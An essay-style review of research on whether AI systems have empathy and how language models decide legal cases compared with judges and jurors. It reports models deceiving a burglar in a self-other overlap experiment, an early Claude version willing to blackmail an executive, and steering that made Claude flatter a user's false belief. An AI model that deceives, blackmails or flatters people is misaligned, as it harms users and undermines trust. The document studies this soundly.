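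### Matching the user's emotion

An empathiser must not confuse the other person's feelings with its own, and Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model keeps speakers' emotions separate. It has one set of representations for the emotion of whoever is speaking and another, almost unrelated set for the emotion of the other party. The first set represents the assistant's emotion when the assistant speaks and the user's when the user speaks, so neither set is specific to the assistant. The researchers found the same arrangement when they replaced the assistant and the user with two invented people. The model therefore distinguishes the current speaker from the other speaker, which is a weaker distinction than one between itself and everyone else.

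The researchers also compared the vectors at the end of a user's message with those just before the model's reply. They used eight messages, including one from a user who had lost his job after fifteen years and one from a user who was ignoring chest pains. The "loving" vector rose before the reply in all eight, whatever emotion the user had expressed. The emotions active at the two points were almost unrelated (correlation 0.11), but that figure exaggerates the difference, because the researchers chose these messages because they called for a reply in a different tone. In another conversation, with a very excited user, the "happy" vector was active at both points, but "calm" was active only before the reply.

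If these states count as emotions at all, the "loving" response resembles compassion more than affective sharing. The nurse who feels sorry for a screaming infant also fails de Vignemont and Jacob's similarity condition, because feeling sorry is unlike the infant's pain. Bloom would probably prefer the nurse's reaction to sharing that pain.

### Traumatic stories and an anxiety questionnaire

A simpler way to find out whether distressing material affects a model is to ask it. Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues did this with GPT-4 between November 2023 and March 2024 in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*. They gave it first-person accounts, about 300 words long, of experiences such as a car accident, a natural disaster and an ambush, followed by a standard questionnaire that measures people's current anxiety. Respondents rate 20 statements, such as "I am tense",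 from 1 to 4, so totals run from 20 to 80.

GPT-4's anxiety score averaged 30.8 with no story, which in a person would mean little or no anxiety. After the traumatic stories it averaged 67.8, well into the range for high anxiety. When a relaxation exercise followed the story, the average fell to 44.4. Neutral texts used in place of the stories raised the score less than any story did, and those used in place of the exercises lowered it less than any exercise did.

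Still, the answers are weak evidence of anxiety. Psychologists can check a person's questionnaire answers against a racing heart, poor sleep or a clinician's diagnosis, but they can't do this for GPT-4. The stories were also in the first person, so GPT-4, which predicts text, may have answered as the narrator would.

The procedure also gives reason to doubt that the score measures anxiety. Ben-Zion and colleagues sent the 20 statements to the model one at a time, each with the whole story. The score of 67.8 is therefore the sum of answers from 20 separate readings, and no anxious state lasted from one question to the next. They reworded the questions and shuffled the answer options to check that the answers were stable, but stable answers can still measure something other than anxiety. The researchers themselves describe the word "anxiety" as metaphorical. For the same reasons, if a model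 had calmly denied having feelings, that would not have shown that it had none.

The experiment does show that descriptions of suffering change a model's later output. The emotion vectors are better evidence of what happens between the description and the output, because researchers can find them without relying on the model's description of itself.

### Making self and other more alike

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model represent others more as it represents itself, hoping that it would deceive them less. They took the idea from brain research. People who perform extreme acts of altruism show more overlap between their responses to their own distress and to other people's, while people with psychopathic traits show less overlap for pain.

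They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whom they were about. In one, the model wants to steal an item and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a man called Bob wants to steal the item and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. They ran both prompts, recorded the activations at one layer, and measured the distance between them:

L = (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here s₁ to sₙ are the activations for the prompt about the model itself, and o₁ to oₙ are those for the prompt about Bob. If a layer had only two activations, 1 and 3 for the first prompt and 2 and 5 for the second, L would be (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. The researchers then adjusted the model to reduce L.

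In the main test, the model is in a house with Bob, a burglar, and both want the same expensive object. Bob asks which room it is in. Directing him to the room with the cheap object counts as deception. The table also gives the distance between self and other, averaged over one type of layer throughout each model.

| Model | Deceptive answers before training | Deceptive answers after | Distance before | Distance after |
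|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.6% | 17.3% | 0.107 | 0.078 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 9.4% | 0.527 | 0.527 |
| CalmeRys-78B | 100% | 2.7% | 0.593 | 0.315 |

Asking the models to be honest had almost no effect. The training also carried over to a treasure hunt it hadn't covered. There, the two larger models stopped deceiving Bob altogether, but Mistral still deceived him almost every time. All three models could still identify where Bob believed an object to be when he had seen it somewhere else, although CalmeRys's accuracy fell from 100 to 95 per cent. So the training had not made them confuse Bob's beliefs with their own.

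It is less clear that overlap made the models honest. In Gemma, the distance in the table did not change. The researchers then measured a different type of layer, where the distance fell from 11 to 7.67, but a measure chosen after the first one failed is less convincing. The training prompts were also very similar to the test. Someone choosing a room for himself would pick the one with the valuables, so a model that learns to treat Bob's case like its own has nearly been taught the honest answer. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) objects that the method rests mainly on intuition and works only if researchers have correctly identified which activations represent self and other. The Claude study partly supports this worry, since it found no emotion representations reserved for the assistant, and the word "you" in a prompt may not refer to anything much like a self.

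These experiments did not examine Bob's feelings. A court also might not want more overlap, because a judge who represented the mother's wishes as his own could misjudge them by failing to allow for a difference between himself and her. Harsanyi's seafood hater misjudges the fish lover in the same way.

### Expressing empathy and having it

Caring is the hardest condition to test. In *In praise of empathic AI* (2024), Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, including Bloom, set aside whether a machine can really have empathy and argue that its expressions of empathy are valuable. They gave ChatGPT prompts based on well-known psychology experiments and found that it expressed empathy for strangers, did not tire, and treated different groups alike. Unlike many of Batson's participants, it also declined to favour the person it was sympathising with, citing fairness.

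Expressing concern is different from being concerned. A recorded apology at a railway station never tires and treats every passenger alike, because nobody is sorry when it plays. A person's patience with a stranger is some evidence that she cares, partly because it takes time and effort. Nobody has identified anything that ChatGPT gives up by being patient, so its steadiness is poor evidence that it cares.

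AI systems' expressions of empathy can also be inconsistent. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* compared how three newer models replied to patients with an unruptured brain aneurysm. Gemini 3 Pro opened with an expression of empathy 85 per cent of the time when the patient feared a rupture, but only 40 per cent of the time when the patient feared the treatment. Claude Opus 4.6 did so more often for fear of treatment (48 per cent) than for fear of rupture (28 per cent). GPT-5.4 expressed almost no empathy in either case. These differences in wording don't prove that any patient got worse advice, but they show that the impartiality Inzlicht and colleagues saw in their informal trials of one system isn't a general property of machines.

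Inzlicht and colleagues also warn that unconditional empathy could encourage harmful behaviour. The steering experiments support this warning. One user believed that his paintings predicted disasters, and Claude normally suggested politely that he was noticing coincidences. With the "loving" vector strengthened, Claude told him that his art was a gift which connected past, present and future. With the vector suppressed, it disagreed more bluntly. Someone who cared about this man would want him to be less frightened and to stop believing something false. Strengthening the vector might have eased his fear, but it did not correct his belief.

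What a model chooses to do for people when it has alternatives would be better evidence that it cares. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities, then scored the activities with the kind of rating used for chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. A caring person would rank them in the same order, but training a model to give approved answers could also produce this ranking. An early version of the same model was willing to blackmail an executive in more than a fifth of trials.

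### Different uses need different parts of empathy

*What Is Required for Empathic AI?*, by Jana Schaich Borg and Hannah Read, argues that developers should stop asking whether a system has "true" empathy and ask which capacities a particular use requires. It compares three medical uses. A program that answers questions on a health forum should make patients willing to follow good advice and to ask again. An assistant such as ElliQ, a robot that reminds older people in New York to take their medicine, must be sensitive to each user's needs and weaknesses. The requirements are more demanding for a system that provides therapy or long-term care, because its makers want patients to feel truly cared for, and some writers think this requires the carer to have real feelings.

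People can also use these capacities separately in ordinary psychological tests. In one test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is out. To say where Sally will look for it, a child has to know what Sally saw and believes, but not what she feels. In tests that use photographs of faces, people only have to say what someone feels. Schaich Borg and Read point out that people can pass either kind of test without feeling anything in particular themselves.

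They also note that definitions of empathy differ on whether it must be accurate. If I wrongly think a friend is sad and try to cheer him up, many people would still call that empathy. A sentencing court needs accuracy, because a judge who is wrong about what the mother fears may impose the wrong conditions on her, however kindly he means them. A program that helped the court would need to describe her fears accurately and keep them separate from everyone else's. It would not need a warm manner to do that. Premise 3 concerns whether it would also need to share her fears.

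Taken condition by condition, the evidence from current language models supports these verdicts:

| Condition | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what someone feels | Shown, for written descriptions | Models outscore people on five tests |
| Having an affective state | Partly shown | Emotion vectors change behaviour, but nobody knows whether the model feels anything |
| Being in a similar state | Partly shown | The vectors sometimes match the user's emotion, but often a "loving" response replaces it |
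| Being in that state because of the other person | Partly shown | Changing what a user writes changes the vectors, which may or may not be feelings |
| Recognising whose state it is | Partly shown | The model separates the two speakers' emotions, but has no known representation reserved for its own |
| Caring about the other person | Unknown | Training could produce kind words and approved preferences without any concern |

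## How do AI systems decide when sympathy and rules conflict?

Researchers can test how a language model treats a sympathetic defendant without knowing whether it feels anything. They can give it the same case twice, change only the defendant, and compare the decisions. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o, repeating an experiment other scholars had run on federal judges.

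### A war crimes appeal

*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) reports the original experiment, in which 31 American federal judges had 55 minutes to decide whether to uphold a war crimes conviction. The case was a lightly modified appeal from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, and the fictitious briefs focused on one easily understood question of law.

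The four versions of the case differed in whether an earlier decision on the same question favoured the prosecution or the defence, and in whether the defendant came across as sympathetic or unsympathetic. Each judge saw only one version. The precedent was weak, but a judge could properly give it some weight, whereas the defendant's personal characteristics were legally irrelevant. In a survey, law professors expected the precedent to matter more.

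The precedent had no detectable effect. The share of judges who upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants, yet the judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and never mentioned what the defendant was like. These figures are rough because only about eight judges saw each version. The 45-point gap amounts to about seven judges, and a moderate effect of the precedent could easily have gone unnoticed.

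In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) report the opposite result for the same case. The 91 students, from elite American law schools, followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's appeal.

GPT-4o decided much as the students had. Posner and Saran gave it the facts, the briefs, and summaries of the statute and the lower court's judgment, then asked it to affirm or reverse. Precedent strongly affected its decisions, but sympathy did not. According to Tech.co's news report *Study*, the students followed precedent about 85 per cent of the time and GPT-4o more than 90 per cent.

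Posner and Saran then tried to make the model decide more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and in another prompt explicitly told it to consider sympathy. It sometimes mentioned the sympathetic facts but treated them as legally irrelevant. These details come from Posner and Saran's post *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, which Anthropic's Claude drafted from their paper and they lightly edited. Claude wrote in the draft that such a model could be valuable where emotion might cloud a judge's view. Posner and Saran added in brackets that they doubted there were many such cases.

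The post also infers that formalism is embedded in the model's architecture. A few failed prompts can't show that, since training could have produced the same habit. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports a more plausible explanation, which Posner gave in an April 2026 lecture. Models learn law from its "official story", the reasoning that judges publish, and have no access to whatever else influenced the judges. The original experiment supports this explanation. If judges who favour a sympathetic defendant write only about precedent, a program trained on their opinions will learn to write, and decide, as though only precedent counted.

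A decision can also follow a precedent too closely. This precedent was weak, so a judge could lawfully have given it little weight, and the model did not clearly do better legal work by following it.

### A car accident

In their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran used a more ordinary dispute and a newer model, GPT-5. They again borrowed an experiment on judges, this time from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters* (2022). In that experiment, 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed a case about a car accident.

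The experiment's eight versions varied which state's law was correct, which party was more sympathetic, and whether the judge had to apply a rule or a standard. For example, a rule might require the judge always to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. A standard leaves more to judgement, since it might require the judge to decide which state has the closest connection with the dispute.

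GPT-5 chose the legally correct state every time. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, a Czech trade magazine's account of the study, gives these figures for it and the other models that Posner and Saran tested:

| Decider | Legally correct decisions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
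| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

With only two states to choose from, guessing at random or always picking Nebraska would be right about half the time. The judges did barely better than that, and two of the models did no better, so not every language model shows formalism of this quality.

Posner and Saran warn against calling every departure from the law a mistake, because a standard gives judges some freedom, which they may use to avoid a result that seems wrong. But this freedom can't explain all the departures. If it did, the judges should have followed the rule much more faithfully than the standard, and Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that they did. Posner also said in his lecture that some judges got the facts or the law wrong.

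This experiment is much weaker evidence about sympathy than the war crimes case seemed to be. GPT-5 did not favour the more sympathetic party, but Klerman and Spamann found no evidence that judges did either, although they had twice as many judges as the earlier study. Perhaps motorists arouse weaker feelings than war criminals. Sympathy did sway judges in the visa and strip-search cases, so the effect is probably real, but its size seems to depend heavily on the case.

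### Sentences close to the average

Both experiments required a yes-or-no decision, whereas sentencing allows a range of outcomes. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared sentences given by versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with those given by 123 retired judges in two fictional cases, involving rape and violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The study concludes that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than people.

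Nobody knows the correct sentence, so the study measured errors against the judges' average instead. A model can be closer to that average than the judges are and still be further from a plausible correct sentence, which the study's reasoning rules out. Suppose three judges give 4, 6 and 8 years. Their average is 6, and they miss it by 2, 0 and 2 years, or 1.33 on average. A model that always gives 7 years misses it by only 1. But if the correct sentence was 4 years, the judges were wrong by 0, 2 and 4 years, an average of 2, while the model was wrong by 3.

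This consistency still has some value for a defendant whose outcome would otherwise depend on which judge was free that morning. But it has limits. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that models' interpretations of legal language were unstable and changed when researchers changed only the format of the question. A court could use a single format, but someone would have to decide which format gives the right answers.

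### Models as jurors

Consistent decisions can also be consistently biased. In *LLMs as Jurors*, Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet a sexual assault case that other researchers had recently used with human mock jurors. They varied the defendant's race and social status, whether one person or five accused him, and whether the accuser had waited 5, 20 or 35 years to report the crime. Each model judged each of the 24 versions 32 times, for 2,304 responses in all.

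On average, the models rated guilt as more likely than people did (64 per cent compared with 59 per cent), yet they convicted less often (21 per cent of the time compared with 49 per cent). The models' verdicts seem closer to the criminal standard of proof, since a juror who thinks a defendant is 64 per cent likely to be guilty should acquit.

Irrelevant facts still affected the models' judgments. Like the human jurors, they were harsher on White defendants, although race has no bearing on guilt. They also rated guilt as more likely when the accuser had reported sooner, which hardly affected people's judgments. Whether this second effect is a bias is debatable, because memories fade, and the models' ratings of how strong the accuser's memory was partly explained it.

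In October 2025, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok deliberated as a jury in a University of North Carolina mock trial based on a real robbery case. UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) reports that they unanimously acquitted a Black teenager whom the real judge had found guilty. One trial can't show whether the models were fairer than the judge or just needed more evidence to convict.

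### Virtuous victims and prestigious employers

People tend to think better of someone's character after another person wrongs her, although being wronged is no evidence of virtue. Psychologists call this the virtuous victim effect and suspect that it motivates people to help victims and punish offenders. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) tested for the effect in five models: Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1, and two versions of ChatGPT 5, Instant and Thinking. Liu aimed for ten usable answers to each question.

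In one version of a story, a student called Lucia lends her iPad to a classmate, who returns it. In the other, the classmate breaks it. Five models rated Lucia's trustworthiness and moral character out of 9. In a comparable experiment, people rated the victim half a point higher than someone who had not been harmed. DeepSeek also rated Lucia half a point higher when the iPad was broken, and the other four models raised her rating by more, up to 1.9 points for Gemini.

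Liu also tested the models for a harsher human bias, the tendency to think less highly of a sexual assault victim if she had at first consented to intimacy. In the human study, people rated such a victim 0.9 points lower than one who had not. Only the two ChatGPT models answered both versions. Neither showed the bias, but both gave the victim the maximum score of 9 each time, so we can't tell whether they would have rated one woman above the other on a scale that went higher.

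Prestige had uneven effects. Human juries made prestigious companies pay about three times as much as other companies for discriminating against employees. Four models multiplied the award by 1.6 to 2.1, and Gemini tripled it. DeepSeek gave a doctor who stole from patients about a year more in prison than a receptionist who did the same, while the gap was about three months at most for the other models that answered. Whether an expert witness came from Yale or Ohio State made much less difference to the models than to people. Gemini's awards in the discrimination case ranged from $20 million to $325 million, and that inconsistency is a worse problem for a litigant than most of these biases.

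Liu had models rate Lucia's character but did not test whether a model that rates a victim more highly would also punish the offender, in this case her classmate, more harshly. For courts, testing this is the obvious next step, since a defendant who hopes for sympathy has as much reason to fear sympathy for the victim.

### When the defendant speaks

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) is the broadest test so far and the one with the newest models. It covers 20 models and 432,000 decisions on 500 invented criminal cases, which GPT-5.4 wrote and a practising lawyer reviewed. In one case, a woman has killed her partner with a single stab wound during a fight. She tells the jury that he had been threatening her for weeks, that she was terrified for herself and her child, and that she is sorry beyond words.

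Each model played twelve jurors of varying politics and decided each case with and without the defendant's statement. A human expert had scored every possible verdict for severity, from 0 for not guilty to 15 for the gravest crime. Wu measured the effect of a statement as

SE = s(without statement) − s(with statement)

where s is the severity of the verdict. If a juror would have convicted at 9 but convicts at 6 after hearing the defendant, SE is 3. A negative figure means that speaking made things worse. The table gives results for six of the models.

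| Model | Average SE | More lenient | Harsher | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.55 | 15.0% | 5.3% | 79.7% |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.31 | 18.7% | 12.2% | 69.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.05 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.11 | 8.8% | 9.0% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.39 | 7.9% | 13.7% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3 | −0.59 | 11.2% | 18.9% | 69.9% |

Fifteen of the 20 models were harsher on average after hearing the defendant. Some simulated jurors took remorse as an admission of guilt, and others distrusted a statement because it was so emotional. Human jurors sometimes react in these ways too. Some of the change may be noise, because a model can answer the same question differently when asked twice. GPT-5.5 became harsher about as often as it became more lenient, which is what random variation would produce.

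The most important factor was whether the defendant's background suited the juror's politics. Playing one juror, GPT-5 Mini wrote that "as a mother" it felt deep compassion for a frightened woman. But Wu had instructed the models to be particular people, including mothers and conservatives, so this result mainly shows how well they portray partial jurors, and a court would presumably not give its software such a role.

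The statements also mix emotion with evidence. Gemini 3 Flash first convicted a woman over a concealed murder weapon, then acquitted her after she explained that she was protecting her family from retaliation. Her explanation is moving, but it may also be a legal defence. The woman who stabbed her partner says he came at her with a bottle. A juror who changed the verdict after hearing that might have been responding to her fear, to her claim that he attacked her, or to both.

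All these companies have since released newer models. The models in Wu's table differ so much from one another that we can't assume the newer ones will behave like any of them.

### Fairer, or missing something?

The obvious reading of the war crimes result is that GPT-4o was fairer than the judges. The defendant's personality was irrelevant to the point of law under appeal, yet it influenced the judges and not GPT-4o. A less likeable defendant convicted on the same facts would have good reason to prefer GPT-4o.

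Posner and Saran, by contrast, lean toward the human judges. Norton and Rapoport quote them in *Cyber-U*, a column for bankruptcy lawyers, as saying that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule when following it would turn out badly. Posner and Saran argue that since GPT-4o decided much as the students did, it is a worse judge than the professionals, unless we think students are better judges.

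This argument is weak. Students could be worse judges because they lack experience with witnesses, lawyers and procedure, and still be right to ignore a war criminal's charm. The experiment shows that the judges treated two men differently, without saying so, because of details the experimenters had chosen to be irrelevant. It doesn't show that the judges noticed anything that would have made following the law a mistake.

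Norton, a bankruptcy judge, describes a more open way to handle a bad rule. If the law compels a result she dislikes, she will "hold my nose and do it", perhaps adding a footnote to urge the higher court to reconsider. She also notes that bankruptcy judges have a limited power to "do equity", or adjust a result for fairness. Neither practice requires her to quietly bend the law for people she likes. A program could also flag a troubling result if its designers asked for that.

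The case for judges is stronger where the law leaves something open. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) argues that we would particularly want judges to decide cases individually when they can use morally relevant information that is missing from an algorithm's training data. But the same study found that simple decision trees with a few cues could accurately model judges' bail decisions, which suggests that judges may use very little of what they are free to consider about a person.

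What counts as reasonable is similarly open. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) asked people and models 25 questions about legal reasonableness. Their answers broadly agreed, but the models' varied far less, and on a question about detaining immigrants a model's answer was higher than a person's in about 94 per cent of pairings. *Human Realignment* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim, 2025) gave GPT moral dilemmas such as the trolley problem and found that its decisions differed markedly from people's. These results show that a model can apply clear rules perfectly and still differ from the public on questions that the law leaves to the public's sense of what is acceptable, though neither shows that the people were right.

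### How to tell the difference

None of these experiments can answer the question, because they rarely vary irrelevant appeal and relevant hardship separately. The war crimes case varied only irrelevant appeal, and Wu's statements varied both at once.

A better experiment would vary the hardship and the eloquence of the plea independently, in a decision where the law allows hardship to count. Suppose a mother is being sentenced for stealing from her employer. In half the versions, her sister can look after the children if she goes to prison, and in the other half they will go into care. Separately, she describes the same facts either flatly or very eloquently. Let R be the drop in the rate of prison sentences, in percentage points, caused by the risk to the children, and I the drop caused by her eloquence.

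Suppose, using invented figures, that judges imprison 60 per cent of the mothers whose sisters can help and 40 per cent of the others, so R is 20. If they also imprison 65 per cent of the plain speakers and 35 per cent of the eloquent ones, I is 30, and how well a mother speaks affects the decision more than her children's situation does. A model with an R of 20 and an I of 0 would be fairer than those judges. A model that scored 0 on both would, like GPT-4o, respond to neither difference, so it would ignore the children's situation, which the judges take into account.

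Someone has to decide beforehand which facts are relevant, and people would disagree about some of them. A panel of lawyers and lay people could classify the facts before seeing any results, and the experimenters could drop any the panel disagreed on. The experimenters should also mention the risk to the children only once, deep in a long probation report, because defenders of human judges claim that judges notice what nobody has pointed out to them. Each decider should rule on the defendant's guilt as well as her sentence. Her children's future is a proper reason for a lighter sentence but has no bearing on whether she took the money, and the judges in the visa case did not keep those two questions separate.

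## Do people accept decisions from machines that cannot feel?

Surveys about AI judges can't show whether a machine without feelings would decide fairly, because people can reject fair decisions and accept unfair ones. But perceived legitimacy matters too, since people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair. Surveys can also show whether the lack of feelings is why ordinary people object to machines making decisions.

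### An empathic judge on paper

Schenk asked 793 students in Zurich and Lucerne to imagine an AI that decides, without human intervention, whether to convict someone of an assault that caused minor injuries. The descriptions varied in whether the AI always reached the same decision when the events were the same, and in whether it could empathise with the accused and the victim. When it could, this empathy influenced its decision. Most students read all four combinations in random order. For each, they rated how far they agreed that it was right for the AI to decide, and that the AI should not be allowed to. Schenk reversed the second rating and averaged the two, which gave 3,007 scores from 1 to 5.

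Consistency raised acceptance by 0.26 points and empathy raised it by 0.45. The difference between these effects is too large to put down to chance. Schenk's model adds them together, so an AI with both qualities would score 0.71 higher than one with neither, a noticeable change on a scale whose ends are only four points apart. But the descriptions and the students' backgrounds together explained only 6 per cent of the variation in the ratings, so most of the disagreement about AI judges had other causes.

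How much students cared about an AI judge's empathy depended partly on their attitudes to other people. Schenk measured this "social orientation" with statements such as "I value connections with other people". Students who scored high were less willing to accept an AI judge and cared more whether it had empathy. The effect of empathy was nearly twice as large for students one standard deviation above the average as for those one standard deviation below it. Students who scored low gave consistency and empathy about equal weight. Students interested in technology were slightly more favourable to AI judges, but they did not value consistency more.

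Students at two Swiss universities may not think like the general public. They also answered between 2021 and 2023, when most people in Switzerland had little experience of AI. Because nobody rated a human judge, the experiment can't show whether people demand more empathy from a machine than from a person.

A more serious limitation is that the AI was empathic only because the description said so. One student may have imagined a machine that shares the defendant's dread of prison, and another a machine that only works out that he dreads it. The empathic AI also used its empathy in deciding, so students would have preferred it to the other version whether they merely wanted the court to take people's feelings into account (premise 1) or thought that a judge must share those feelings (premise 3). We can't tell from the 0.45 points how many students held the second view.

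### Doubts about thinking and doubts about feeling

In one study from *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018), 240 Americans and Canadians read about parole decisions. Half read that a supercomputer called CompNet made the decisions, and the other half read that a committee of experts and community representatives did. On a five-point scale of acceptability, the committee averaged 3.42 and CompNet averaged 1.80.

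They also rated each decider's mental capacities. The committee scored 3.70 for the capacity to feel things like pain, fear and compassion, while CompNet scored 1.20, close to the minimum. The difference was smaller for the capacity to think, plan and communicate, where the committee scored 3.88 and CompNet 2.73.

Bigman and Gray then estimated how much of the gap in acceptability was associated with each of these beliefs. They did the same for a doctor or a computer deciding on risky surgery for a child, and for an officer or a computer ordering a drone strike. In some versions, they told participants that the computer totally lacked compassion, while the human had plenty. The table shows five of their results, converted to points on the five-point scale.

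| Decision | Told that the machine lacks compassion? | Gap between human and machine | Linked to doubts about thinking | Linked to doubts about feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parole | No | 1.62 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Surgery, child dies | Yes | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Surgery, child recovers | No | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.36 (may be chance) |
| Drone strike, four children die | Yes | 1.28 | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| The same drone strike | No | 1.12 | 0.42 | 0.54 |

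In the surgery cases, the two beliefs together account for more than the whole gap. Once the analysis controlled for both, participants were, if anything, slightly more favourable to the machine.

A machine's lack of feeling seems to matter more to people when someone has just pointed it out. The two drone studies are the best evidence, because they differed only in whether the description mentioned compassion, although some of the difference in their results could be chance. For parole, the closest of these decisions to sentencing, doubts about the computer's thinking accounted for more than four times as much of the gap as doubts about its feelings.

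One weakness of these estimates is that Bigman and Gray measured the beliefs without changing them. Someone who dislikes the idea of a parole computer may rate its mind lower for that reason. In another study, they tried to change people's beliefs by having the medical computer say either in a flat voice that it had no emotions or in an expressive voice that it had them. The expressive version raised the computer's score for feeling from 1.14 to 1.95, but acceptability rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, which could easily be chance.

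Bigman and Gray suggest that a machine with apparent feelings may have unnerved people, cancelling out any benefit. A Finnish experiment fits this explanation. According to Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception of the Morality of Their Decisions*, people judged the same choice in a life-and-death dilemma to be less ethically sound when a humanoid robot made it than when a human or a traditional-looking robot did.

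It is also possible that participants didn't believe the computer, since its score for feeling was still only 1.95 out of 5. This would help explain why empathy made a difference in Schenk's experiment, where the description presented the AI's empathy as a fact. Bigman and Gray's participants had only the computer's own statements to go on, as would defendants in a real court. A company can make a sentencing program sound warm far more easily than it can make it feel, and Schenk notes that critics already call making machines seem human in this way "humanwashing" and regard it as manipulative.

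### The overlooked applicant

People are also averse to machine decisions in hiring, where hardly anyone expects the decision-maker to share their feelings. In *Applicants' Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-driven Hiring Procedures*, Lavanchy, Reichert and colleagues asked 249 people to imagine applying for a job that suited them. Participants rated the process 7.95 out of 10 for fairness when the hiring manager chose whom to interview and 3.79 when an algorithm chose. When an algorithm assisted the manager, the rating was 4.97, much closer to the rating for the algorithm alone than to the rating for the manager alone.

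Disappointment does not explain this. In a second experiment, 272 people also learned whether they had got an interview. Those the algorithm shortlisted rated the process 5.11, compared with 7.30 for those the manager shortlisted. The rating from the algorithm's shortlisted group did not differ significantly from that of people the manager rejected.

Two further studies suggested that people expect an algorithm to miss what is distinctive about them. The researchers didn't tell participants how the algorithm worked, so participants rated whatever they imagined. This may have been older software that searches for keywords and might reject an applicant for a statistician's job because she called herself a "numeric modeler". But the worry is reasonable, and it also applies in court. The mother who stole from her employer could fear that a program would take into account only the theft, the sum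 and her clean record, and leave out the fact that she has children. A program that read the whole probation report might remove that fear without feeling anything.

### A hearing before an algorithm

The voice effect makes a procedure seem fairer to people who have had their say. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2021) tested two large samples of Americans to see whether this effect disappears when the listener is a machine.

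The first experiment had 1,710 participants. Each read about John Smith, a 25-year-old who wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter after a bank teller died of a heart attack during his robbery. He was always refused. Either a human or an algorithm made the decision, and the researchers described both as highly competent. John had a hearing in some versions but not in others. If he appeared before the algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions. The reasoning was either easy to follow, so that anyone could see how much each factor had counted, or too complex to explain simply.

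On a seven-point scale, participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's. A hearing raised fairness ratings by 0.30 points, and understandable reasoning raised them by 0.31.

The second experiment used only the bail case and had 5,086 participants, enough to check whether a hearing does less good before a machine. These are the average fairness ratings, calculated from the published results:

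| Decider | No hearing | Hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.59 | 4.95 |
| Algorithm | 4.08 | 4.30 |

A hearing made both the human and the algorithm seem fairer. It helped the human slightly more, but that difference could be due to chance, so the gap between them doesn't narrow when both offer a hearing. It shrinks only if the algorithm offers a hearing and the human does not, and even then the human is rated higher, at 4.59 to 4.30. If the algorithm also gives understandable reasons and the human gives neither reasons nor a hearing, the ratings are almost equal.

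Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". It could be useful where people now get no hearing, as when an office settles a small claim or a benefits dispute from paperwork alone. It is much less useful in criminal courts, because the mother would already have a hearing before a human judge.

Chen and colleagues also asked why people thought the algorithm less fair in the bail case. They attributed 29 per cent of the gap to doubts about its accuracy and 27 per cent to doubts that it had considered all the relevant facts. They attributed 12 per cent to doubts that it had understood John's perspective, and only 2 per cent to the belief that John would not feel he had a good opportunity to speak. They had told participants that the algorithm was very accurate, but many evidently didn't believe it.

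Like Bigman and Gray's estimates, these percentages depend on assumptions that nobody can verify. A defender of empathy could also object that feelings matter more in sentencing than in bail decisions, which depend mainly on whether someone will run away or reoffend. The first experiment gives this objection a little support. The gap between human and algorithm was 0.35 points for the camera, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the sentence, the order we would expect if people minded the lack of feeling. But the differences between these gaps could easily be due to chance. If people objected mainly to the lack of feeling, the gap should have been much larger for the prison sentence than for the camera.

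### The same words with a different label

In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak ran experiments on emotional support that separated the effect of who wrote a message from the effect of who the recipient thought wrote it. Messages written by AI made people feel more heard than messages written by humans, but people felt less heard when they believed a message came from AI.

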